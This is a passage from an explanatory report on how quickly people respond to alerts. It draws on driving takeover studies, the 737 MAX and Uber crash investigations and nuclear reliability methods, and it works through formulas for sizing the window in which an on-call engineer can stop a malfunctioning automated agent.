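A control-room study shows how much a measurement depends on where it starts and ends. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had people run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. The last and hardest also set off a flood of alarms. The analysis covered 87 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The researchers defined "reaction time" as the time until a person switched the faulty control from automatic to manual. For the first fault, they measured "response time" up to the person's last adjustment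 of the valve.

Response time helped predict who would fail, but reaction time didn't. This fits the distinction between an acknowledgement and a deciding command, since a quick first action doesn't guarantee a successful one. But the support is weaker than it seems, because "response time" had a different meaning in the third fault. The researchers used it there to mean how long people kept the reactor from overheating, so a longer time was better. The prediction pooled all three faults, and in one of its two statistical models longer response times went with fewer failures, probably because of this change in meaning.

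Both times were also measured from the start of the fault, not from the alarm. One group had an AI assistant that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed the steps to recover. In the two easier faults, that group reacted and recovered faster than a group without the assistant. Some of that gain must come from earlier detection, and how much faster the people themselves became can't be worked out from the published figures. The assistant made no clear difference to speed in the alarm flood.

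The same study tested the advice to show alarm response procedures on the operator's screen. Operators responded faster with on-screen procedures than with paper ones in the easiest fault, but the format had no clear effect in the other two. The study does not give average times in its text, so the best figures are still from the Louisiana experiment, where professional operators took 19 to 26 seconds per alarm.

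### Other tasks, long watches and sleep

Most people who receive an alert are doing something else. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers responded more slowly when they had another task, and their times varied more. Other driving experiments show which tasks cause the most delay:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
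| Having the eyes closed | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Interacting with other traffic | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Request by sound instead of only a light or text | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Request by vibration instead of only a light or text | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures come from Zhang and colleagues' comparisons within experiments, and each of the last four rows is based on five or fewer experiments. In *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, Shi and Bengler also found that drivers take longer to respond after activities that occupy their hands or block their view.

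The delay from a handheld device comes mostly from moving the hands back to the wheel, so it doesn't apply to an engineer whose alert arrives on the phone she is holding. The advantage of sound and vibration should apply much more widely, because people see a message that appears only on a dashboard only if they look there, whether they are driving or writing code on another screen.

The length of a shift matters most for people who have to spot problems themselves. Someone watching a screen for rare signals starts to miss more of them over time, often within the first half-hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A loud alert reduces the problem because the person no longer has to watch steadily, but a tired person may still take longer to understand the alert. A company can check for this by recording, alongside each response time, how long the person had been on duty when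 the alert arrived.

People take longer to respond when they are asleep because the alert has to wake them first, and they may sleep through it. They also think slowly for a while after waking. This effect, called sleep inertia, is usually worst in the first few minutes and can last half an hour or more. An engineer woken by an alert with a 12-minute response window would have to make the whole decision while still affected.

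Paging records capture the first delay better than the second. A half-awake engineer can acknowledge an alert almost by reflex and then sit on the edge of the bed trying to remember which database it means. Many companies track the mean time to acknowledge, which omits this second delay and, if the software leaves out unanswered alerts, the people who slept through the first. A better record separates the nights from the days and shows the command as well as the acknowledgement:

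| Invented on-call data | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to acknowledge | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Median time to the deciding command | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| No command within 12 minutes | 3% | 25% |

The median response takes twice as long at night as during the day, but the last row shows eight times as many missed windows at night. If the company pooled day and night alerts, its many daytime alerts would hide this problem. Drivers with their eyes closed took control about a second late, but they only had to open their eyes and steer, so that delay is no guide to how long an engineer needs to wake up and diagnose a fault. A company that sends alerts at night needs to measure how long its own staff take to respond at night.

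### Choosing to wait

A late response doesn't always mean that the person was unable to respond sooner. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on braking, between drivers' ability to act quickly and their motivation to do so. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. In the 25 studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, people took longer when they had more time:

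| Time available | Average take-over time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

These rows come from different studies, so something besides the time available could explain the differences. But when Zhang and colleagues compared short and long limits within the same experiments, people took 1.35 seconds longer on average to respond under the longer limit. A measured response time therefore depends partly on the deadline people had at the time. If the company moves its backup from 03:15 to 03:30 and puts the new deadline in the alert, engineers may use some of the extra time to check the logs, which is often worthwhile. An earlier review of 11 driving studies linked longer limits to takeovers that were slower but also better.

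Experienced people may wait on purpose. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with intermediate or substantial experience, and their timing varied less. Experienced participants said they waited to give the robot a chance to free itself.

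Waiting seems to have helped. The robot explored more of the tunnels after the more experienced people stepped in than after novices did or when nobody did. Novices' help made no significant difference, although they were about as confident as the most experienced group. In one of the four tunnels, however, the robot did better without help.

Only five participants had substantial experience. The statistics also appear to treat the 108 runs (27 people in four tunnels) as coming from different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The robot never sent an alert, so participants were deciding when to step in rather than responding to a message. Most said they would prefer the robot to ask for help.

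Patience made sense because a stuck robot loses only exploring time. The same habit would be harmful with the database agent, which destroys more records every minute and never recovers them. An engineer who has seen the agent recover from a hundred failed queries might reasonably give it a few minutes, unless the alert says that the deletions become permanent at 03:15. The most experienced engineers may therefore not be the fastest to respond, so a company should look at what they achieved by waiting as well as how long they took.

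People may also hold back because they think a case is already lost. In August 2024, Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had an AI agent handle some customer service chats on its Taobao marketplace while a worker supervised. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, compared what workers did after taking over a chat, depending on the reason for the takeover:

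| Reason for the takeover | Chats | Average delay before a reply | 95% confidence interval | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker decided to step in | 1,362 | 18.7 seconds | 17.8–19.5 | 9.9 |
| Software found a problem beyond the AI's ability | 4,879 | 20.0 seconds | 19.6–20.4 | 10.0 |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 954 | 21.0 seconds | 19.9–22.0 | 8.9 |

Workers replied most slowly and sent the fewest messages when the software alerted them to a frustrated customer. Wang and colleagues interpret this as disengagement. If workers had been slower because they were thinking harder, they would probably have written more. Customers rated these chats nearly a point lower, on a five-point scale, than similar chats that a person had handled from the start.

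The difference in delay is small, though, and the one-second gap between the two kinds of software alert could be chance, because their confidence intervals overlap. Alibaba randomly chose which workers would supervise the AI, but it couldn't do the same for which customers got angry, and angry customers may be harder to answer. The figures also measure the average wait before each reply after the takeover, not how long the worker took to notice the alert and take over, which a designer of an escalation path would want to know first.

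The alerts about frustrated customers tended to come late in the chat, after the frustration had built up. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, they usually did so earlier, and ratings fell by about half a point. If late alerts discourage workers, faster detection could both leave them more time to respond and give them a case that still seems worth saving. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but didn't test it, because Alibaba did not vary the timing of the alerts.

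### Using figures from another field

A company that hasn't measured its own response times shouldn't substitute published times from simpler tasks, which at most show how short a response could conceivably be. A driver who hears a takeover request already knows that the job is to drive, and usually has only to brake or steer. The Louisiana operators needed about seven to ten times as long per alarm as the average driver in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. An engineer needs minutes to find out what an unfamiliar agent is deleting.

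Findings about what causes delay are more likely to apply in other settings than measurements of how long the delay lasts. Surprise and competing tasks affect attention and recognition, which everyone who answers alerts relies on, so an on-call team can expect both to slow its responses, even if nobody knows by how much. A result is less likely to hold elsewhere when it depends on a feature of one job, such as the distance between a driver's phone and the steering wheel.

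Drivers got faster at their second takeover, but every request they received required a takeover. Where most alerts are false, the cry-wolf effect may outweigh the benefit of practice, so a team's response times may not improve with experience as the drivers' did.

One pattern in drivers' response times may be worth applying to engineers, with caution. Across 397 groups of drivers, tasks that took longer on average also produced larger differences between people. The correlation between the average and the standard deviation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. If the same is true of engineers, adding a fixed safety margin to the average won't work, because 5 extra seconds could cover most slow drivers in a 2-second task but would make no practical difference to a team that averages 10 minutes.

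## Response times assumed for pilots and drivers

Regulators have to approve an aircraft or a car before crews or drivers use it, so nobody may have measured how fast they respond to its faults. The manufacturer then assumes a response time, which goes into the same subtraction as a measured one, and the resulting window looks just as exact.

### The immediate response assumed for the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner has larger engines than the older 737 it was developed from, and they tend to push its nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A false reading from one sensor could activate it. Pilots could stop the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS started again 5 seconds later.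 To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that Boeing classified the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing chose "major" because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement, trim against it at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using the cutout switches.

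Boeing told the NTSB that it makes these assumptions for all its models. The assumptions matched a flight test guide from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, which assumes that after a failure the pilot will "take immediate action to reduce or eliminate" heavy forces on the controls. Accounts of the certification often put the assumed response at about four seconds, but the passage that the NTSB quotes gives no number, only the word "immediate", which can't be compared with a measured response time.

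Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, so the pilots did not get the other alerts it would set off. The test therefore showed how pilots respond to a single problem with clear signs.

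### What the two crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, and alerts for these disagreements appeared. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about 5 seconds later MCAS started again. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

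None of the alerts identified the faulty sensor or included an instruction to use the cutout switches. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but this movement stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had the same fault and countered several movements before the captain switched off the cutout switches. He then turned them back on, saw the problem return, and switched them off again for the rest of the flight.

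After the accident, the FAA ordered a revised procedure that described the signs of a false sensor reading and stressed the cutout switches. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar fault soon after leaving Addis Ababa. According to the NTSB, MCAS moved the stabilizer for 9 seconds. About 3 seconds after it stopped, the captain trimmed partly against it, and about 5 seconds after he finished, MCAS moved it again. He countered this too, and the crew discussed the cutout switches, then apparently used them. The crew therefore took at least 17 seconds (9 + 3 + 5), plus the time spent trimming and talking, to use the switches after MCAS first moved the stabilizer.

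The aircraft was still out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder showed two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. MCAS then moved the stabilizer again, and the nose went down. All 157 people on board died.

Both crews quickly trimmed against the force, which was the easy part of what Boeing had assumed they would do. The hard part was recognising that several alerts and a moving stabilizer called for one particular procedure. The assessment used a single word for both parts, so it had no separate allowance for diagnosis. The NTSB stressed when announcing its recommendations that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which it left to the investigators leading each inquiry.

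### The NTSB's recommendations and later US changes

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to redo the 737 MAX assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time accounting for every alert that might sound at once. If pilots might respond differently, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB also asked for the same review of all other airliners certified in the United States, and for the FAA to tell foreign regulators.

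Two more recommendations were for the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses and to write those methods into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The last two recommendations were for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts occur at once, and for a requirement to install such systems.

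Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. From the end of 2022, the act barred the FAA from certifying an airliner unless its alerting system helps the crew prioritise their actions. Congress later exempted aircraft whose makers had applied before the act, including the last two versions of the 737 MAX, but required additions to the whole MAX fleet, such as a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. In August 2024 the FAA published a revised rule on system safety assessments. Better prioritised alerts should make diagnosis faster, but manufacturers still need evidence of how long it takes.

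### An alert 0.2 seconds before a collision

Uber's self-driving test cars relied on a person who was supposed to respond without any alert. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A single operator sat at the wheel. Her instructions were to watch the road with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, ready to take over. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

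| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car kept its speed of 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | By turns an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | The software predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
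| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and held back braking for 1 second, with no alert |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turned the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had tracked her for more than five seconds before the impact, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it failed to predict that she was crossing the road.

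Uber introduced the 1-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Delay timers in process plants serve much the same purpose, but in Tempe the pause used up five-sixths of the 1.2 seconds that remained.

An earlier alert would have helped only if it had left time to brake. The police found that the car could slow down at 0.92 g on that road, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 44 mph it would stop in about 22 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. To stop short of the woman, the operator therefore had to brake at least 1.1 seconds before the moment of impact:

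| If an alert had sounded at | Seconds before impact | Seconds left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The first radar detection | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| The time when Volvo's own warning system would have sounded | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| The software's recognition of an emergency | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| The actual alert | 0.2 | None |

About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the automated driving was switching off. This is only one measurement, but it is close to the 2.72-second average from the driving experiments. With that response time, she could have stopped the car only if an alert had sounded when the software first detected something. The software's prediction at that point did not justify an alert, and sounding one for every object beside the road would risk the cry-wolf effect.

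The Volvo figure comes from a simulation that Volvo ran after the crash. The car came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In the simulation, Volvo's automatic braking started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's path, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, the result suggests that automatic braking could have prevented the death in less time than most people need to respond.

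The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It also described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown such behaviour. It therefore had little evidence for its assumption that a lone operator would keep watching the road.

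After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention while they drove. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could no longer prevent a collision.

### Ten seconds before the car stops itself

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) requires the car to keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its own speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it.

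When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. The car keeps driving and switches off any film or game on its own screens. If the driver has not taken over, the car must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. It normally waits at least 10 seconds after the start of the demand before beginning its default action, a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights, slows down and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

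The regulation treats some situations differently:

- After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may begin at once.
- If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself without waiting for the driver.
- Before an event that the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching that point if nobody responds.

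Under the last rule, the 10 seconds also imply a minimum distance. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Under the regulation, it should brake at no more than about 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre, and braking to a stop at that rate takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. A car that holds its speed while it waits must therefore issue the demand at least 19 seconds and 520 metres before the end of the motorway.

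Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in the driving experiments, but the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers took more than 25 seconds. This suggests that a driver who mistakes the demand for a routine one might still be reading when the car starts to slow down, though it doesn't prove that 10 seconds is too short for an insistent demand. Finding out how often drivers respond that late on real roads would require records of real demands.

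The regulation also limits slow responses by requiring the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. At least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, must have confirmed the driver's availability in the past 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds. This should catch most sleeping drivers, but a driver who is awake and blinking may still not know what the traffic is doing.

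A takeover counts as complete when the driver switches the system off, which she can do by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating. A car can detect these actions reliably, but like the takeover times in the driving experiments, they don't show whether the driver has made a good decision. A driver who takes the wheel after 2 seconds also loses the remaining 8 seconds she was allowed, because the system stops driving as soon as she takes over. A manufacturer that wants to know whether 10 seconds is enough should therefore study how people drive just after the takeover as well as how soon they touch the wheel.

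The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists several amendments proposed in 2025, so a designer needs the current text. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a broader regulation that covers fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as No. 185. Some systems under it will still hand control to a person, called the "fallback user" in the draft guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

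According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on a safety case, which is a reasoned argument backed by evidence, and on monitoring vehicles after they go on sale. Connected Automated Driving quotes the draft as asking that a system drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Under this approach, an approval authority could ask a manufacturer for measured takeover times and reject an unsupported assumption. It would also have to judge whether the measurements were good enough, which is harder than checking whether a car meets a fixed time limit.

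### The case for a fixed figure

That difficulty is one of the best arguments for a fixed number. Two laboratories testing the same car will agree on whether it kept driving for 10 seconds but could easily disagree on whether a safety case is convincing. Without a common figure, a manufacturer could choose whatever response time its sensors allow. Engineers also need a number early in the design, because a car that must issue a demand 520 metres before the end of the motorway needs a map or sensor that reaches that far.

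An assumed response time of a few seconds may be reasonable when one clear signal calls for one rehearsed action. The 747 pilots handled the emergencies they had practised, and drivers braked for a red stop sign in under a second. It is unsafe to apply that figure when there are several alerts and an unfamiliar cause, but the guidance did not limit the figure to simpler cases, which made it easy for Boeing to do so.

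Fixed times work best as requirements for the machine. A manufacturer can make every car keep driving for 10 seconds after a transition demand, however slow the driver is. Boeing could only predict that every pilot would recognise a runaway stabilizer immediately, so that assumption needed testing with all the alerts the fault would set off.

The company with the database agents could adopt a fixed figure in the same way, by requiring the monitor to send its alert at least 13 minutes before the backup. Engineers can build and test a system that follows this rule. With 1 minute allowed for stopping the agent, the engineer on call has 12 minutes to respond. The company can only predict that the engineer will respond in that time, and in the invented night-time records, a quarter of the alerts got no response within 12 minutes.

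## Calculating the intervention window

A company might accept missing a quarter of its night-time deadlines if the worst result were a late report, but not if each miss destroyed customer records. A designer therefore has to estimate how often people will respond too late and compare that share with what the company can tolerate. The calculation has five steps:

1. Establish the harm deadline.
2. Subtract the detection time and the stopping time, which leaves the intervention window.
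3. Compare the window with the full range of response times, including the time alerts wait for a free person, and work out what share would come too late.
4. Choose the largest tolerable share of missed deadlines.
5. If the estimate is above that share, change the design and calculate again.

In the database case, the first two steps gave a window of 12 minutes. The third step needs more work.

### The share of responses that come too late

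The simplest method is to count the late responses. In the invented example of 20 night-time alerts, a quarter missed the 12-minute window. Counting can't give the share that would miss a 30-minute window, because the company stopped timing after 20 minutes. To estimate that share, analysts fit a curve to the response times they have.

Nuclear analysts often use a method called HCR/ORE, short for Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments. The Electric Power Research Institute based it on simulator exercises with nuclear plant crews. A review of such methods by the NRC gives the formula:

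probability of no timely response = 1 − Φ(ln(window ÷ median) ÷ σ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Window | The time available for understanding and deciding, after subtracting the time needed to carry out the action |
| Median | The time within which half of the responses arrive |
| σ (sigma) | How widely response times spread around the median: the standard deviation of their natural logarithms |
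| ln | The natural logarithm |
| Φ (phi) | The share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value |

For a team with a median response time of 4 minutes and a σ of 0.9, a 12-minute window is three times the median. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and dividing by 0.9 gives 1.22. 89% of a bell curve lies below that value, so the team misses 11% of its deadlines. In a spreadsheet, the calculation is 1-NORM.S.DIST(LN(12/4)/0.9,TRUE).

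A σ of 0.9 means that about two-thirds of responses take between 1.6 and 9.8 minutes, which is the median divided and multiplied by about 2.5. The invented daytime records had the same 4-minute median, but the company missed only 3% of its deadlines, which implies a σ of about 0.6. The difference matters most in long windows:

| Window | Missed if σ = 0.9 | Missed if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (the median) | 50% | 50% |
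| 6 minutes | 33% | 25% |
| 12 minutes | 11% | 3% |
| 17.6 minutes | 5% | 0.7% |
| 32.5 minutes | 1% | 0.02% |

With a σ of 0.9, the mean response time is 6.0 minutes, because a few very slow responses pull it above the median. If the window equals the mean, about a third of responses will come too late. The 95th percentile is 17.6 minutes and the 99th is 32.5, so cutting missed deadlines from 5% to 1% requires a window almost 15 minutes longer.

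The Electric Power Research Institute recommends finding the median and σ by timing a plant's own crews in a simulator. If that is impossible, analysts can ask operators for estimates or use figures from the original experiments. An earlier version of the method adjusted the median for stress, experience and the quality of the displays, but the institute dropped those adjustments because the experiments did not support them. These factors now affect the result only through the measured times, so one team's median does not reliably predict another's.

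Nuclear analysts also choose σ according to the kind of task. The NRC's 2012 fire guidance separates actions a crew takes as soon as a signal appears, actions that must wait until a reading reaches a set level, and actions the crew must finish before a reading reaches a limit. Stopping the database agent before the backup belongs to the last group.

A company with unanswered alerts can't calculate σ directly because some response times are missing, but it can estimate σ from a percentile. The night-time records have a median of 8 minutes, and 75% of the alerts got a command within 12. On a bell curve, 75% of values lie below 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so σ is ln(12 ÷ 8) ÷ 0.674, or about 0.6. With this σ, 6% of alerts would be expected to remain open after 20 minutes, but three of the 20 alerts (15%) did. With so few alerts, the gap could be chance. It could also mean that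 some engineers slept through the alert, since the formula assumes that everyone eventually responds. If the gap persists as records accumulate, the company should count those cases separately and add them to the total.

### Waiting and uncertain deadlines

The response times must include the time an alert waits before anyone starts on it. If the company measures them in drills, when the engineer has nothing else to do, the formula will underestimate the share of missed deadlines. Suppose the team with a σ of 0.9 is free for four alerts out of five, but the fifth waits 5 minutes while somebody finishes another case. The team then has only 7 minutes to respond, and it misses 27% of such deadlines. Its share of missed deadlines across all alerts rises from 11% to 14%.

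An uncertain harm deadline has a similar effect. If the backup starts at 03:11 on half the nights and at 03:19 on the others, the average window is still 12 minutes. But the team misses 22% of the 8-minute windows and 6% of the 16-minute ones, so the average miss rate is again 14%. A designer who doesn't know how often the short window occurs should base the whole calculation on the short window.

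*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, makes the same point about nuclear plants. Analysts usually represent the time a crew needs with a single figure, such as the mean or the 95th percentile, which can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions. The paper's alternative is to compare the full distributions of time needed and time available. The NRC has funded work at the same laboratory on ways to calculate the chance that the time needed exceeds the time available.

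### Choosing a tolerable share

The tolerable share of missed deadlines depends on how often real problems occur and how much harm each one does. Suppose the database agents make 10 dangerous mistakes a year, and each loss of records loses the company 500 hours of work. If the company missed 11% of the deadlines, it would lose about 550 hours a year. If it will accept only one such loss of records in ten years, it can miss no more than 1% of its deadlines, and the window has to be at least 32.5 minutes.

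The required window can also come straight from the target:

required window = median × e^(z × σ)

Here e is about 2.718, and z is 1.64 for a 5% target or 2.33 for 1%.

For a quick first check, the Electric Power Research Institute offers a more cautious curve. It assumes a 50% chance of failure when the window is twice the median and about 10% when it is four times the median. The chance falls to 1%, the lowest value on the curve, when the window is ten times the median, or 40 minutes for this team. The NRC's reviewers pointed out that even these failure probabilities can be lower than those analysts traditionally use for a first estimate.

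### Comparing the remedies

The team has a 12-minute window and needs 32.5 minutes to meet its target. It could lengthen the window, speed up the response or reduce its dependence on a single person:

| Change to the design | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| The monitor detects the fault in 1 minute instead of 2 | 9.5% |
| A clearer alert cuts the median from 4 minutes to 3 | 6.2% |
| The second engineer gets the alert if there is no command after 5 minutes | 3.0%, if delays are independent |
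| The backup moves from 03:15 to 03:30 | 1.7% |
| Two engineers get the alert at once | 1.2%, if delays are independent |
| The system stops the agent at minute 14 if nobody has answered, and the stop works 99% of the time | 0.1% |

Earlier detection helps little here because the monitor is already fast. Even with instant detection, the engineer would miss 8% of her deadlines. If the monitor took 10 of the 15 minutes, she would have only 4 minutes and would miss half of her deadlines, so earlier detection would help far more.

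Slowing the dangerous action is often easier than getting people to respond faster. Moving the backup takes almost no effort and more than doubles the window. Better still, the database could mark records as deleted but keep them for a day before erasing them. The gain may be smaller than the formula suggests, because people tend to take longer when they have more time. The company should therefore measure its response times again after the change. Limiting the size of each action reduces the damage from a missed deadline, though it doesn't lengthen the window. For example, an agent that can delete only 100 records without new permission can't destroy the whole database while the engineer is asleep.

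An automatic stop has the best figure in the table, but it also interrupts harmless work. With 100 false alerts a day, stopping the agent at every alert would delay 100 harmless jobs. If the system stops a job only when nobody responds in time, and people are no slower to respond to false alerts than to real ones, about 11 harmless jobs a day would stop. Whether stopping is the right default depends on what the interruption could damage.

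### When a second responder is slow too

If two engineers each miss 11% of deadlines and their delays are unrelated, they will both miss the same deadline about 1.2% of the time (0.11 × 0.11). Their delays will rarely be unrelated, though, because the same phone network may fail for both, or each may assume that the other has taken the case.

Two engineers who never communicate can still both miss a deadline because the fault is hard to understand. Suppose one fault in five is hard, and each engineer misses 45% of the deadlines for hard faults and 2.6% for the rest. Each still misses 11% of deadlines overall, but both miss the deadline for 4.1% of faults, more than three times the 1.2% expected if their misses were independent.

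A 1983 nuclear method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, has a way of allowing for such links. Analysts choose one of five levels of dependence, each with a weight between 0 and 1. The chance that the second person fails when the first has failed is then:

weight + (1 − weight) × chance that the second person would fail alone

With the weights in the NRC's review, the second engineer's value changes as follows:

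| Dependence | Weight | Second engineer misses when the first has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11% | 1.2% |
| Low | 0.05 | 16% | 1.7% |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 24% | 2.7% |
| High | 0.5 | 56% | 6.2% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 11% |

The data behind THERP are sparse and mostly date from the 1960s, and its creators filled the gaps with judgement, so the table is better for testing how much an assumption matters than for predicting a miss rate. If the company needs a miss rate of 2% or less, a second engineer is enough only at zero or low dependence. The company can reduce dependence by using a different phone network for each person, naming one of them as owner, and giving the second person evidence from a separate instrument.

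### Exposure when an agent acts quickly

The window calculation works when the harm arrives at a particular moment, such as the start of the backup. Many automated systems instead do a little irreversible harm with every action. For these systems, the useful quantity is exposure, the number of harmful actions the system completes before it stops:

exposure = actions per minute × total delay

The total delay is detection time plus response time plus stopping time. Suppose a billing agent begins sending 50 wrong invoices a minute, and the same team answers its alerts. Detection takes 2 minutes and stopping takes 1:

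| Response time | Total delay | Wrong invoices sent |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 350 |
| Mean, 6.0 minutes | 9 minutes | 450 |
| 95th percentile, 17.6 minutes | 20.6 minutes | 1,030 |

Multiplying the mean, 450, by the number of incidents in a year gives the expected annual total. The 95th percentile shows how bad a single night might be.

If the company can tolerate 100 wrong invoices, the agent reaches that number after 2 minutes, just as the alert goes out. The window is zero and no engineer could be quick enough. The company can turn the formula round to find a safe speed:

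maximum actions per minute = tolerable exposure ÷ total delay

With a total delay of 20.6 minutes, the agent must send fewer than 5 invoices a minute. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, because 20 copies with the same fault would send 1,000 wrong invoices a minute between them.

If a speed limit would make the agent useless, the company could instead hold every invoice for 30 minutes before sending it. The first wrong invoice would then have a harm deadline of 30 minutes and an intervention window of 27 minutes, which the team would miss only 1.7% of the time. The agent could work at full speed, but correct invoices would also reach customers half an hour later.

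### How nuclear plants check the time

Nuclear plants have standard procedures for checking whether people can act in time. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024) covers how to identify actions with a time limit, calculate and validate the limit, and track it afterwards. Tracking matters because a change to a pump or a procedure can shorten a window that was long enough when the plant opened.

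An earlier edition set the minimum times that a plant's design had to give operators before a safety analysis could rely on them to act. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering information company, these minimums were meant to help designers decide whether an operator could perform an action or whether it had to be automatic, not to estimate how long operators take.

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) gives a fuller procedure for actions that staff take outside the control room after a fire, such as opening a valve by hand. It compares the time available, from the signal that action is needed to the harmful consequence, with the time required to diagnose the problem, collect tools, travel to the equipment, act and check the result.

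An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. The analysis has four parts:

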